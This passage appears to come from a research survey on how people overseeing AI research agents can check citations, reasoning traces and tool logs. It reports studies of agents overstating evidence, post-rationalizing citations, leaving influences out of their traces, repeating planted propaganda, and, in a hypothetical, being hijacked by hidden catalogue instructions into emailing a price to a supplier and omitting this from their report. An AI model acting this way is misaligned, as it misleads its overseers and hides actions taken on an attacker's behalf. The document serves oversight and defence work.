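Medicine has had more of these audits than most fields, because a doctor may act on an answer without time to read the guideline behind it. One of the best known, SourceCheckup (2025), tested whether the sources cited by seven models supported their answers to medical questions. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of the responses lacked full support, and about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. These figures are compatible because a single unsupported statement leaves a response without full support. If 30% of statements lack support and errors fall at random, about 83% of five-statement responses will contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.7⁵).

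Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter system, in which the model must quote the words that support each claim so that the doctor doesn't have to open the source. They gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with the relevant sections of four clinical guidelines. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section, and a language model judged whether the quotations were enough to establish the claim.

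Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. They supported at least part of the claim in 97.7% of cases, so the usual problem was that the claim included details missing from its quotation, such as which patients a dose applies to. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The model had therefore been given most of the missing evidence but had not quoted it. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims on the original task, at 78.3%, so newer or larger models are not necessarily better at it.

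These results should worry an overseer less than SourceCheckup's. A doctor who reads a quotation that supports only half of a claim can see which half is unsupported, and she knows which section to read for the rest. But she has to compare the quotation with the claim, because a genuine quotation under every sentence makes an answer look fully documented even when it isn't.

### Overstated conclusions in newer models

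A report can also mislead even when each of its citations is defensible. Suppose the trade magazine's survey did find that B delivers 97% of its orders on time, but only for orders of under 500 valves, and a second article describes B's trouble with large orders. The agent cites both and concludes that B is the most reliable supplier. Each page supports part of the conclusion, but together they don't justify it for an order of 5,000.

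Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They extracted the main conclusions from reports by seven systems, including several models from the second half of 2026. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another for exceptions and contradictions. A judge model then rated how far the conclusion overstated the evidence, from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant a material overstatement.

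Every system overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every set of questions. On the largest set, the share was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are probably too high, since one of the human reviewers agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement. But even if the rates were a third lower, overstatement would still be common in all the systems.

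One reason may be that the agents rarely opened the pages they cited. Their records show that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned. Luna's extracts were typically 585 characters long, and the qualifications in a document often come later. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instruction alone had nearly as large an effect.

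The manager would have trouble noticing this kind of error, because if she checks the survey, she will find the 97% figure there. To catch the error, she would have to read both articles and decide whether the conclusion follows from them, which is much of the work she had given to the agent.

Comparable figures for the newest systems are scarce. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored reports from nine systems in November 2026, including ChatGPT's research agent running on GPT-6. Its evidence score combines the quality of sources with the support they give, so it doesn't show how often citations support the claims they are attached to. Its checking procedure improves on a simple pass or fail because it checks the cited page first, searches elsewhere if necessary and records what it could not resolve.

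### What an unsupported citation tells the overseer

Suppose the manager opens the survey and finds that the 97% belongs to supplier A. She may wonder whether someone has tampered with the agent. How strongly the error suggests tampering depends on how often sound recommendations contain the same kind of error.

Suppose that 5% of the recommendations she receives are corrupted and that each recommendation has three citations. Suppose also that a citation in a sound recommendation supports its sentence 80% of the time, which is near the lower end of what Du and colleagues found for research agents. If errors are independent, 49% of sound recommendations contain at least one unsupported citation (1 − 0.8³). Suppose the share is higher for corrupted recommendations, at 80%. Out of 1,000 recommendations, about 464 of the 950 sound ones and 40 of the 50 corrupted ones then contain an unsupported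 citation. Finding one therefore raises the chance that the recommendation is corrupted from 5% to about 8% (40 out of 504).

The finding would mean much more if agents cited more accurately:

| Citations with support in sound recommendations | Sound recommendations with at least one unsupported citation | Chance of corruption after finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 5% |
| 80% | 49% | 8% |
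| 95% | 14% | 23% |
| 99% | 3% | 59% |

Errors probably cluster in the weaker reports, so fewer sound recommendations may contain a fault than the middle column suggests, which would make finding a fault stronger evidence of tampering. But the assumption that corrupted recommendations have more unsupported citations favors the manager, because a planted source that the agent quotes accurately passes every test of support. The calculation hardly matters for a long report, because if 80% of citations are supported, practically every sound report with 41 citations contains an unsupported one, and finding one doesn't help her detect tampering.

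She should still respond to the faulty citation, because B's delivery record was one of the main reasons for choosing B and she now has no evidence for that record, whoever caused the mistake. Rejecting every recommendation with a faulty citation would turn away about half of the sound ones. It would be better to hold the order and ask for a source for that one figure, which would also deal with the fault if it turned out to be deliberate.

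## Whether the agent's conclusion rested on the sources it cites

Even if every link in the recommendation works and every page supports the sentence that cites it, the agent may have chosen supplier B for some other reason and added the citations afterwards.

### Support and dependence

It is harder to check whether a citation is faithful than whether the cited source supports the sentence, because faithfulness depends on how the agent arrived at the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement.

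In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and a model answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document that says so. If the model took its answer from the document, the citation is faithful. But the model also learned the capital in training, so it may have answered from memory and then picked a document that agreed. In that case, the citation is still correct but post-rationalized. The user sees the same answer and link either way.

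The manager can ignore this difference if she only wants to know whether B's valves meet the safety standard, because the certifier's register shows whether they do, whatever role it played in the agent's choice. But the difference matters if she wants to know why the agent chose B, for example to predict whether it would drop B if the certificate lapsed.

The difference also affects how much the citations prove together. An agent that decided on B first and then looked for support could probably have found three favourable pages about A or C too. Each page would support the sentence that cites it, but together they would be weak evidence that B is the best choice.

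### The planting probe

Post-rationalization leaves no mark on the finished answer, so Wallat and colleagues looked for it by changing what a model read. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. The probe has four steps:

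1. The model receives a question and five passages, and writes an answer with citations.
2. The researchers take a short phrase that the model gave a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the doctored passage in the set.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the doctored passage for that phrase.

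A bare phrase at the end of an unrelated text is not evidence, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it, but Command R+ often did not. When the researchers added such a phrase to a passage that the model had considered relevant but had not cited, the model then cited it 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for passages it had cited for some other statement and 12% for randomly chosen passages.

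The experiment doesn't establish a general rate of post-rationalization, although *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalized, and Wallat and colleagues summarize their result in similar terms. A model could take "Emperor penguin" from the right passage in the first run and still cite the planted phrase in the second. It could also answer from memory in the first run and not cite the planted phrase in the second. The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, which makes post-rationalization plausible, but the rate in ordinary answers could be higher or lower than 57%.

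### A reproduction with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the probe in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They told the model to end each sentence with exactly one citation. Then they copied four consecutive words from a sentence that had a citation into a passage that the sentence did not cite.

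In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

A model might cite the doctored passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan added a control in which they planted nothing. They subtract one rate from the other:

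attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | nothing planted)

On Natural Questions, the citation moved to the doctored passage for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%). In the control, it moved there for none, as the design guaranteed. The researchers had chosen a passage that the model's first answer did not cite for the claim, and without the planted words the model received the same input again and gave the same answer.

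The control matters more in another version of the probe, where the planted words go into a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited this passage somewhere in its answer in 58 of 69 cases with the words planted and in all 69 without them, so the high count alone is not evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

Khan and Bhuyan ran the main version on three more sets of questions. They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The teams rewarded correct final answers, and the one that built R-Search also rewarded steps in its search.

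| Questions | Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The training did not detectably improve citation faithfulness. The only statistically significant change was for R-Search on RAGTruth, where faithfulness worsened by 3.0 points. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. Khan and Bhuyan attribute the lack of improvement to the reward, which depends on the answer and not on the citation, so an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still receives the full reward.

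### Why one study finds 57% and the other 14%

Part of the gap between 57% and 14% comes from different denominators. Wallat and colleagues counted only the runs in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which were 63–70% of the total, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every run. As a share of every run, Wallat and colleagues' 57% would be roughly 36–40%. The control can't explain the gap, because it subtracts nothing from the 14%.

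Differences in citation format probably explain some of the rest. Command R+ can attach several sources to one phrase, so it could cite both the doctored passage and the original, whereas Qwen could cite only one. Wallat and colleagues also planted the whole cited phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan planted four words of a sentence. The two models differ in size and training too, and nobody has tested these differences separately.

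Neither figure transfers easily to the manager's agent. Commercial agents run on much larger and newer models than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. Khan and Bhuyan also switched off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but it removed the stage where post-rationalization could do the most damage. An agent that leans towards B early may search for praise of B and never retrieve the complaints.

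Khan and Bhuyan also question what the probe detects. They had instructed the model to answer only from the passages, and the doctored passage does contain the planted words, so citing it might be a clumsy way of following instructions. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

### What reasoning traces leave out

The agent may write in its reasoning trace that it chose B because of the survey, but that helps the manager only if such statements reflect what influenced the choice.

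Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. A team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen did this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the traces acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

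Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4% when the hint was a leaked answer key, 53.9% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

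These percentages depend on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study, 75% in Young's, and 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025). Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and he defined acknowledgment more broadly. When he scored the same data with a different automated procedure, the average rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. In all three studies, DeepSeek-R1 left out the hint's influence in at least a quarter of cases. Chua and Evans also found a large improvement over older models. A DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the hint's influence only 7% of the time.

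An overseer who never sees the trace learns even less. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the traces and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases the words appeared in the trace but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Keyword matching is crude, since a word such as "pattern" or "source" can appear for other reasons, but the gap is large enough to matter to the many users who see only the answer or a summary of the reasoning.

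Hints are artificial, but traces can mislead without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions by looking for contradictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) illustrates their method with a model that answers yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. The manager could try something similar by asking in one run whether A is more reliable than B, and in another whether B is more reliable than A. If the agent says yes both times, the reasons in at least one of the traces did not determine its answer.

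### Influences that arrive through tools

In most of these experiments the hint is in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from web pages, emails and files that its tools return. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built FACE-Eval to test whether it matters where the hint appears. They gave 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each model also received text about the user's leanings, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes, with identical wording, in a tool's output.

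Gema and colleagues then counted the answers that took the user's side, and checked whether the trace recorded a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference. They combine the two into a rate of unverbalized adoption:

unverbalized adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose trace records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the trace records the decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers follow it without a record.

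On all 15 models, answers more often followed a preference without the trace recording that decision when the preference came from a tool result than when it came from a user message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Traces were also less informative when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a chain of emails, than when a summary stated it outright. About a quarter of answers from the largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, followed a preference inferred from raw tool results, with no record of the decision in the trace.

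Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, but this did not reliably help. The gap between the two routes narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the traces became less informative about the user's message.

Some of the answers would probably have taken the user's side anyway. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had stayed neutral without the information, which reduces this problem, but some of the agreement could still be coincidence. They also scripted the tool call, so the models did not choose what to look up. For the manager, the pattern matters more than the exact rates. If she writes in her request that she prefers European suppliers, the trace will probably mention it. The trace is less likely to mention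 the preference if the agent picks it up from her old emails, and the same may be true of a remark on a web page.

### Search agents that pass over what they find

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined the traces of search agents one step at a time. These agents alternate between writing a thought, running a search and reading the results. Xu and colleagues checked whether each search followed from the thought before it, whether the next thought made proper use of the results, and whether the final answer appeared in the last thought. A language model judged the first two. These are the results for three agents on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page:

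| Agent | Correct answers | Search follows from thought | Next thought uses the results | Answer appears in last thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch mostly searched for what their thoughts called for, but over 40% of their thoughts after a search ignored the results, contradicted them or made claims the results did not support. DeSA did badly on all three tests, and its searches usually did not match its thoughts. Yet the three agents answered about equally well, so the manager could not infer from an agent's record of good answers that its traces describe how it works.

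These scores measure whether a trace is coherent. An agent could write a coherent trace about the survey and still have chosen B for another reason. Incoherence is more informative, because if a thought contradicts the page the agent has just read, the trace can't be a good account of how the agent used that page.

Training can improve coherence. VERITAS, a training method from Xu and colleagues, rewards an agent for using its search results as well as for correct answers. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the share of thoughts that made proper use of the results rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same scoring model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the agent may partly have learned to write what that model scores highly. Khan and Bhuyan propose a comparable reward for citations, which would penalize an agent whenever its citation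 follows planted words.

### Incomplete traces can still be informative

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint experiments set the wrong standard. A trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, they say, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They replaced traces that had failed the hint test, by not mentioning the hint, with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so in those cases the trace had influenced the answer.

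They also sampled many traces for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from a small Google model mentioned it was close to 90%. For two other models, the chance stayed below 50%, and for hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples made little difference. The possibility that a hint missing from one trace appears in another is a fair objection to calling the traces false. It helps an overseer less, because an overseer normally reads one trace and needs that trace to mention the influence.

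METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a stronger case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It points out that the usual hints, such as "the answer is A", are simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect them in the trace. METR instead gave models math problems they could not solve on their own and clues that often took several steps to decipher. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

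METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. Only three had traces that plausibly omitted both the steps and any mention of the clue. METR also had another model read the traces, without seeing the clues, and decide whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It caught about 99% even when the clues were trivial, although the traces often did not acknowledge those clues.

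Arav Dhoot found a similar split in a replication of related work, using 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without admitting it, but when the hints required computation, they rarely did so more often than chance would predict. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes the same split in the wider literature, where reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task, but a model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

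This reply is convincing for tasks that require written reasoning. If the manager's agent has to combine unit prices, shipping, import duty and a volume discount, it will probably do the sums in its trace, where she can check them. But many of the influences she worries about require no reasoning. An agent can favour B because B came first in the results, or because a page called B the industry leader, without mentioning that in its trace.

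METR's high detection rate may not carry over to her case either. Solving a hard mathematics problem honestly produces a derivation, so a correct answer without one looks suspicious. A supplier recommendation has no such derivation, and a few plausible sentences about delivery times look much the same whether or not they were the reason for the recommendation. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and this prompt may have led them to mention the clues more often.

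More capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to work out elementary steps internally and write only the crucial ones. OpenAI hides the model's original reasoning, so the researchers gave the model a tool to write its reasoning into. If the finding also holds for the hidden reasoning, METR's argument will apply to fewer tasks as models improve.

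The two camps disagree less about practice than their papers' titles suggest. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a trace needs further verification before it can explain a model's behaviour, but they recommend still using traces for communication and monitoring. METR likewise warns against taking traces at face value. The manager therefore has good reason to investigate a suspicious trace, but a clean trace is weak evidence that nothing else influenced the agent.

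### Running the agent again without a source

She can test dependence more directly by taking a source away and running the agent again. *The Deterministic Horizon* turns this into a score for each document:

score = P(claim | document present) − P(claim | document removed)

The manager can apply the same idea to the recommendation. Suppose the agent recommends B in 9 of 10 runs with the survey and in 5 of 10 without it. The score is 0.4, which suggests that the survey mattered, but with so few runs the margin of error is about 0.36 either way. She would need dozens of runs for a firm answer, which is reasonable for a large contract but not for every order.

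Changing a source can reveal more than removing it. She could give the agent a copy of the survey with B's figure changed from 97% to 79%. If the report still gives 97%, the agent got the number from somewhere else. If the report gives 79% but still recommends B, the sentence about deliveries depended on the survey, but the recommendation did not. Citation faithfulness, as Wallat and colleagues define it, covers only the sentence, but she has to approve the recommendation.

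A low score doesn't prove that the agent ignored a page. If B's certificate appears both in the register and on B's own website, removing either page alone may change nothing, even if the agent read and used both. She would have to remove both together to test whether the agent relied on them.

She should also test the pages in the tool log that the agent opened but did not cite. In the hijacking example, hidden instructions in the reseller's catalogue determined the recommendation, so removing any of the three cited pages might not change it, but removing the catalogue probably would.

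## What citations show when sources are planted or the agent is hijacked

If the purchasing manager removes the page with the trade magazine's survey and runs the agent again, she can learn that the recommendation depended on the survey, but not that someone working for supplier B wrote it.

### Why a planted page passes the citation tests

A citation is correct when the cited page supports the agent's sentence. The agent writes that B delivers 97% of its orders on time, and the survey gives that figure, so the citation is correct. But comparing the sentence with the survey doesn't show whether B really delivers that many orders on time.

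Suppose the manager is unusually thorough. She opens the link and finds the survey, with the 97% next to B's name. She runs the agent many times with and without the survey, and it chooses B far more often with it. The source exists, supports the claim and influenced the choice, yet the recommendation is corrupted. Comparing the runs was unlikely to expose the plant, because a planted page works by influencing the agent.

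Looking for faulty citations can lead the overseer to reject sound recommendations more often than corrupted ones. Suppose again that a recommendation has three citations and that an ordinary citation supports its sentence 80% of the time. About 49% of sound recommendations then contain at least one faulty citation (1 − 0.8³). In a corrupted recommendation, suppose one citation links to a planted page whose message is so plain that the agent always quotes it correctly. Only the other two citations can be faulty, so 36% of corrupted recommendations contain a faulty citation (1 − 0.8²). If she rejected every recommendation with a faulty citation, her false alarm rate would be 49% and her detection rate 36%. Her d′ would be −0.33, which is worse than chance.

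### What the link still offers

A citation gives the manager a page to investigate. If the agent had asserted the 97% without a citation, she would have nowhere to start.

She can find out who owns the magazine and whether B advertises in it or pays for it. She can check the survey's date, since one published two weeks after her company announced the purchase is more suspicious than one from three years ago. She can also look for a similar figure from someone unconnected to B, or call two of B's customers. These checks take longer than finding a number on a page, and much of the evidence she needs is elsewhere.

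An overseer can learn little about who owns a page from its name. Lawfare describes a July 2024 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Ten leading AI models repeated false stories linked to a Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time, and they failed to recognize that sites called the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" were Russian propaganda. A person who saw either name cited under an answer could mistake it for a local newspaper.

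### Three links to one source

Suppose the agent cites three pages for B's delivery record instead of one. How much that adds depends on where the three pages got the figure. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds that B is reliable by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(page reports a good record | B is reliable) ÷ P(page reports a good record | B is unreliable)

Suppose the manager starts with even odds that a supplier is reliable, and an honest survey reports a good record for 80% of reliable suppliers and 20% of unreliable ones. A report of a good record then has a likelihood ratio of 4.

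| What the three pages are | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that B is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent honest surveys | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 98% |
| One honest survey and two copies of it | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 80% |
| One planted survey and two copies of it | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 50% |

A copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it would repeat the figure whether or not the figure was true. The planted survey also has a ratio of 1, because its author would have praised B regardless. Three links to copies of one page count as one piece of evidence, or as no evidence if the page was planted. The copying may be innocent, as when several trade sites reprint the same press release.

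An agent can help by tracing reports to their origin, which can show readers that several reports rest on a single source. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked two models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 relayed the claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the Russian Defence Ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation.

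Without such a note, an agent that counts pages will favour whoever publishes the most. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to American Sunlight Project figures reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard believes the network mainly aims to influence chatbots rather than human readers.

### Assistants that cited propaganda

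Most of the documented cases concern politics. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a test of how five leading models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. *AI Manipulation*, Miller's page on the report he co-wrote, describes the foundation, whose name suggests a human rights charity, as a sanctioned Russian influence operation with links to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) also covered the findings.

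About one in six of the 3,000 responses supported or amplified the outlet's claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Another 31% used the claims without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them. In one case, a Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, and cited the Foundation as its source. OpenAI responded to the report by pointing out, among other things, that ChatGPT cites its sources openly. That is a reasonable defence only if readers can recognize the source, and even a well-informed reader would have had trouble doing so in the 31% of responses that left it out.

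flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post, accepts that chatbots play along with made-up stories about one time in six when someone asks leading questions. Its objection is that Demos did not show that Russia had rigged the websites to influence AI models. If the objection is right, some of these pages are ordinary propaganda and not planted sources in the strict sense. The reader of the answer faces the same false claim and the same link either way.

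GDI's own test, from October 2026, used topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Researchers call such a gap a data void. Each model gave 128 answers to questions about contested or false claims:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

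Multiplying the first two rows shows that about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's stated the claim as fact. Answers also varied between runs. Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times the researchers asked about Volnoye. In one it found no evidence that Russia held the village, and in another it reported the capture as settled. One of Claude's two web search methods produced no citations, so the researchers had to infer its sources from the text of its answers.

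Other tests have had better results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to popular chatbots and search engines, and the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The choice of topics may explain much of the difference, because NewsGuard had fact-checks for the falsehoods in NPR's test, while GDI deliberately chose subjects on which a search would return little except propaganda.

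Few people write about the delivery record of a valve maker, so the manager's question probably resembles GDI's more than NPR's. A small amount of false material can be enough to change an AI's answer. In Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, a journalist describes publishing a false ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and two of Google's AI products were repeating the ranking, sometimes with a remark that it might be a joke, though Claude did not treat it as true.

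Blocking known bad sites may not change the answers. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports a Reporters Without Borders investigation, which found that most chatbots still gave users access to Russian state media that the EU has sanctioned. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which cut the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to be meaningful. Claims spread to sites that aren't on any list, and a site set up last week to praise supplier B won't be on one either.

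### Models that can recognize a fabrication but seldom mention it

The manager might hope the agent will notice a planted page and warn her in its reasoning. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each model ranked seven cosmetics, food supplements, job postings or holiday rentals. During the task, a simulated search returned a fabricated research abstract that gave the model a reason to prefer one of the seven. The abstract was about something that does not exist, such as an invented cosmetic ingredient.

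In most of the four categories, the two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the favoured option in their top two more often than they otherwise did. GPT-5.4 and the Grok models mostly did not, and sometimes ranked it lower. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference.

The companies don't release these models' raw reasoning, so Davidson and colleagues asked each model to explain its ranking. Another model then read 1,600 of the explanations from the runs with a search result. It found that the models identified the invented concept or the abstract as an attempt at manipulation in only 2.1% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model that did this consistently, in 6% to 10% of its explanations depending on the category. A stricter judge model from another company counted fewer cases.

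Opus 4.8 identified the manipulation more often, in 10% to 32% of its explanations, when the same abstract came in the user's message after the list of options. Gema and colleagues found a similar gap between tools and user messages in experiments without an attacker.

The models were silent even though they could recognize the fake abstract. When Davidson and colleagues asked them directly whether it was genuine, seven of the eight called it fake in 98% to 100% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 80%. Most models also recognized that the concept was invented. While ranking, they apparently either did not check whether the abstract was genuine or did not act on the answer. In one case, Opus 4.8's explanation called the abstract fabricated, but the model still moved the option up. When explanations mentioned the concept, the ranking change they described differed from the actual one about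 30% of the time.

These results suggest an easy check: the manager could paste the survey into a fresh session and ask whether it looks genuine. But every abstract in that probe was fabricated, so the probe measured a 98% detection rate but not how often the check would wrongly flag genuine abstracts.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a test that does reveal false alarms. They had the models rate how real concepts seemed, and measured how well the ratings separated real concepts from invented ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For real concepts that had been around for decades, every model scored at least 0.98. For real concepts that first appeared between February and September 2026, after the models' training data ended, scores fell to 0.56–0.71. An order to distrust anything unfamiliar would thus mostly raise a model's threshold for accepting something as real (the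 "criterion" in signal detection theory), and the model would reject many genuine new products along with the invented ones.

The abstracts were also less convincing than they could have been, because Davidson and colleagues did not try to optimize them. A planted survey with plausible figures for real suppliers might be much harder for a model to recognize than a study of an ingredient that doesn't exist.

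### What a hijacked agent reports and what the log records

A planted survey at least appears among the citations, but if an outsider has hijacked the agent, the manager may have no link to investigate. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that an agent can carry out an injected action without leaving any trace of it in its final answer.

The hijacking by way of the reseller's catalogue shows how far the agent's report and the tool log can diverge:

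| What happened | Agent's report | Tool log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened B's price list | Cites it | Records it |
| The agent opened the reseller's catalogue | Omits it | Records it, with the text that came back |
| The agent emailed the maximum price to B's sales office | Omits it | Records the recipient and the message |
| The hidden instructions caused the choice of B | Omits it | Contains the instructions, but not their effect |

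The manager can find the email in the log, but she would have to rerun the agent without the catalogue to learn whether the instructions also determined the recommendation.

An overseer could instead tell the agent to report anything suspicious that it reads. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) found that a common defence can make models report fewer injections. They hid about 4,300 human-written injections in otherwise harmless emails, then told two models to summarize the emails and raise an alert about suspicious content. Neither model obeyed the injections. Llama 3.3 70B raised an alert for 89.8% of them, but SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to resist injections, did so for only 54.6%. The extra training may have taught the model to ignore injected text without reporting it.

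Filters that scan incoming text have trouble detecting manipulation that doesn't look like an instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. The sender either claimed that the company had already authorized the assistant to act or made a neutral request. Two filters from Meta did roughly no better than chance at telling the versions apart (they scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). They were trained to catch phrases such as "ignore all instructions", and the emails contained no such phrases.

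A filter can't tell whether a claim of approval is true just by reading it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that any fixed rule will either let some false claims through or block some true ones. The argument also applies to planted sources, since the sentence about B's deliveries reads the same whether the 97% is real or invented. The argument is weaker for an agent that can check a claim elsewhere, for example by asking the person who supposedly gave approval.

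### Tracing a hijack to its point of entry

Suppose the manager reads the log and finds the email to B's sales office. She now needs to know what caused it, so that she can keep the agent away from the source and look for other damage. The catalogue containing the hidden instructions may be one of hundreds of items in the log, and the agent may have done legitimate work between reading them and sending the email.

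Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, built a system for this kind of investigation. It works backwards from a tool call that somebody has already identified as suspicious:

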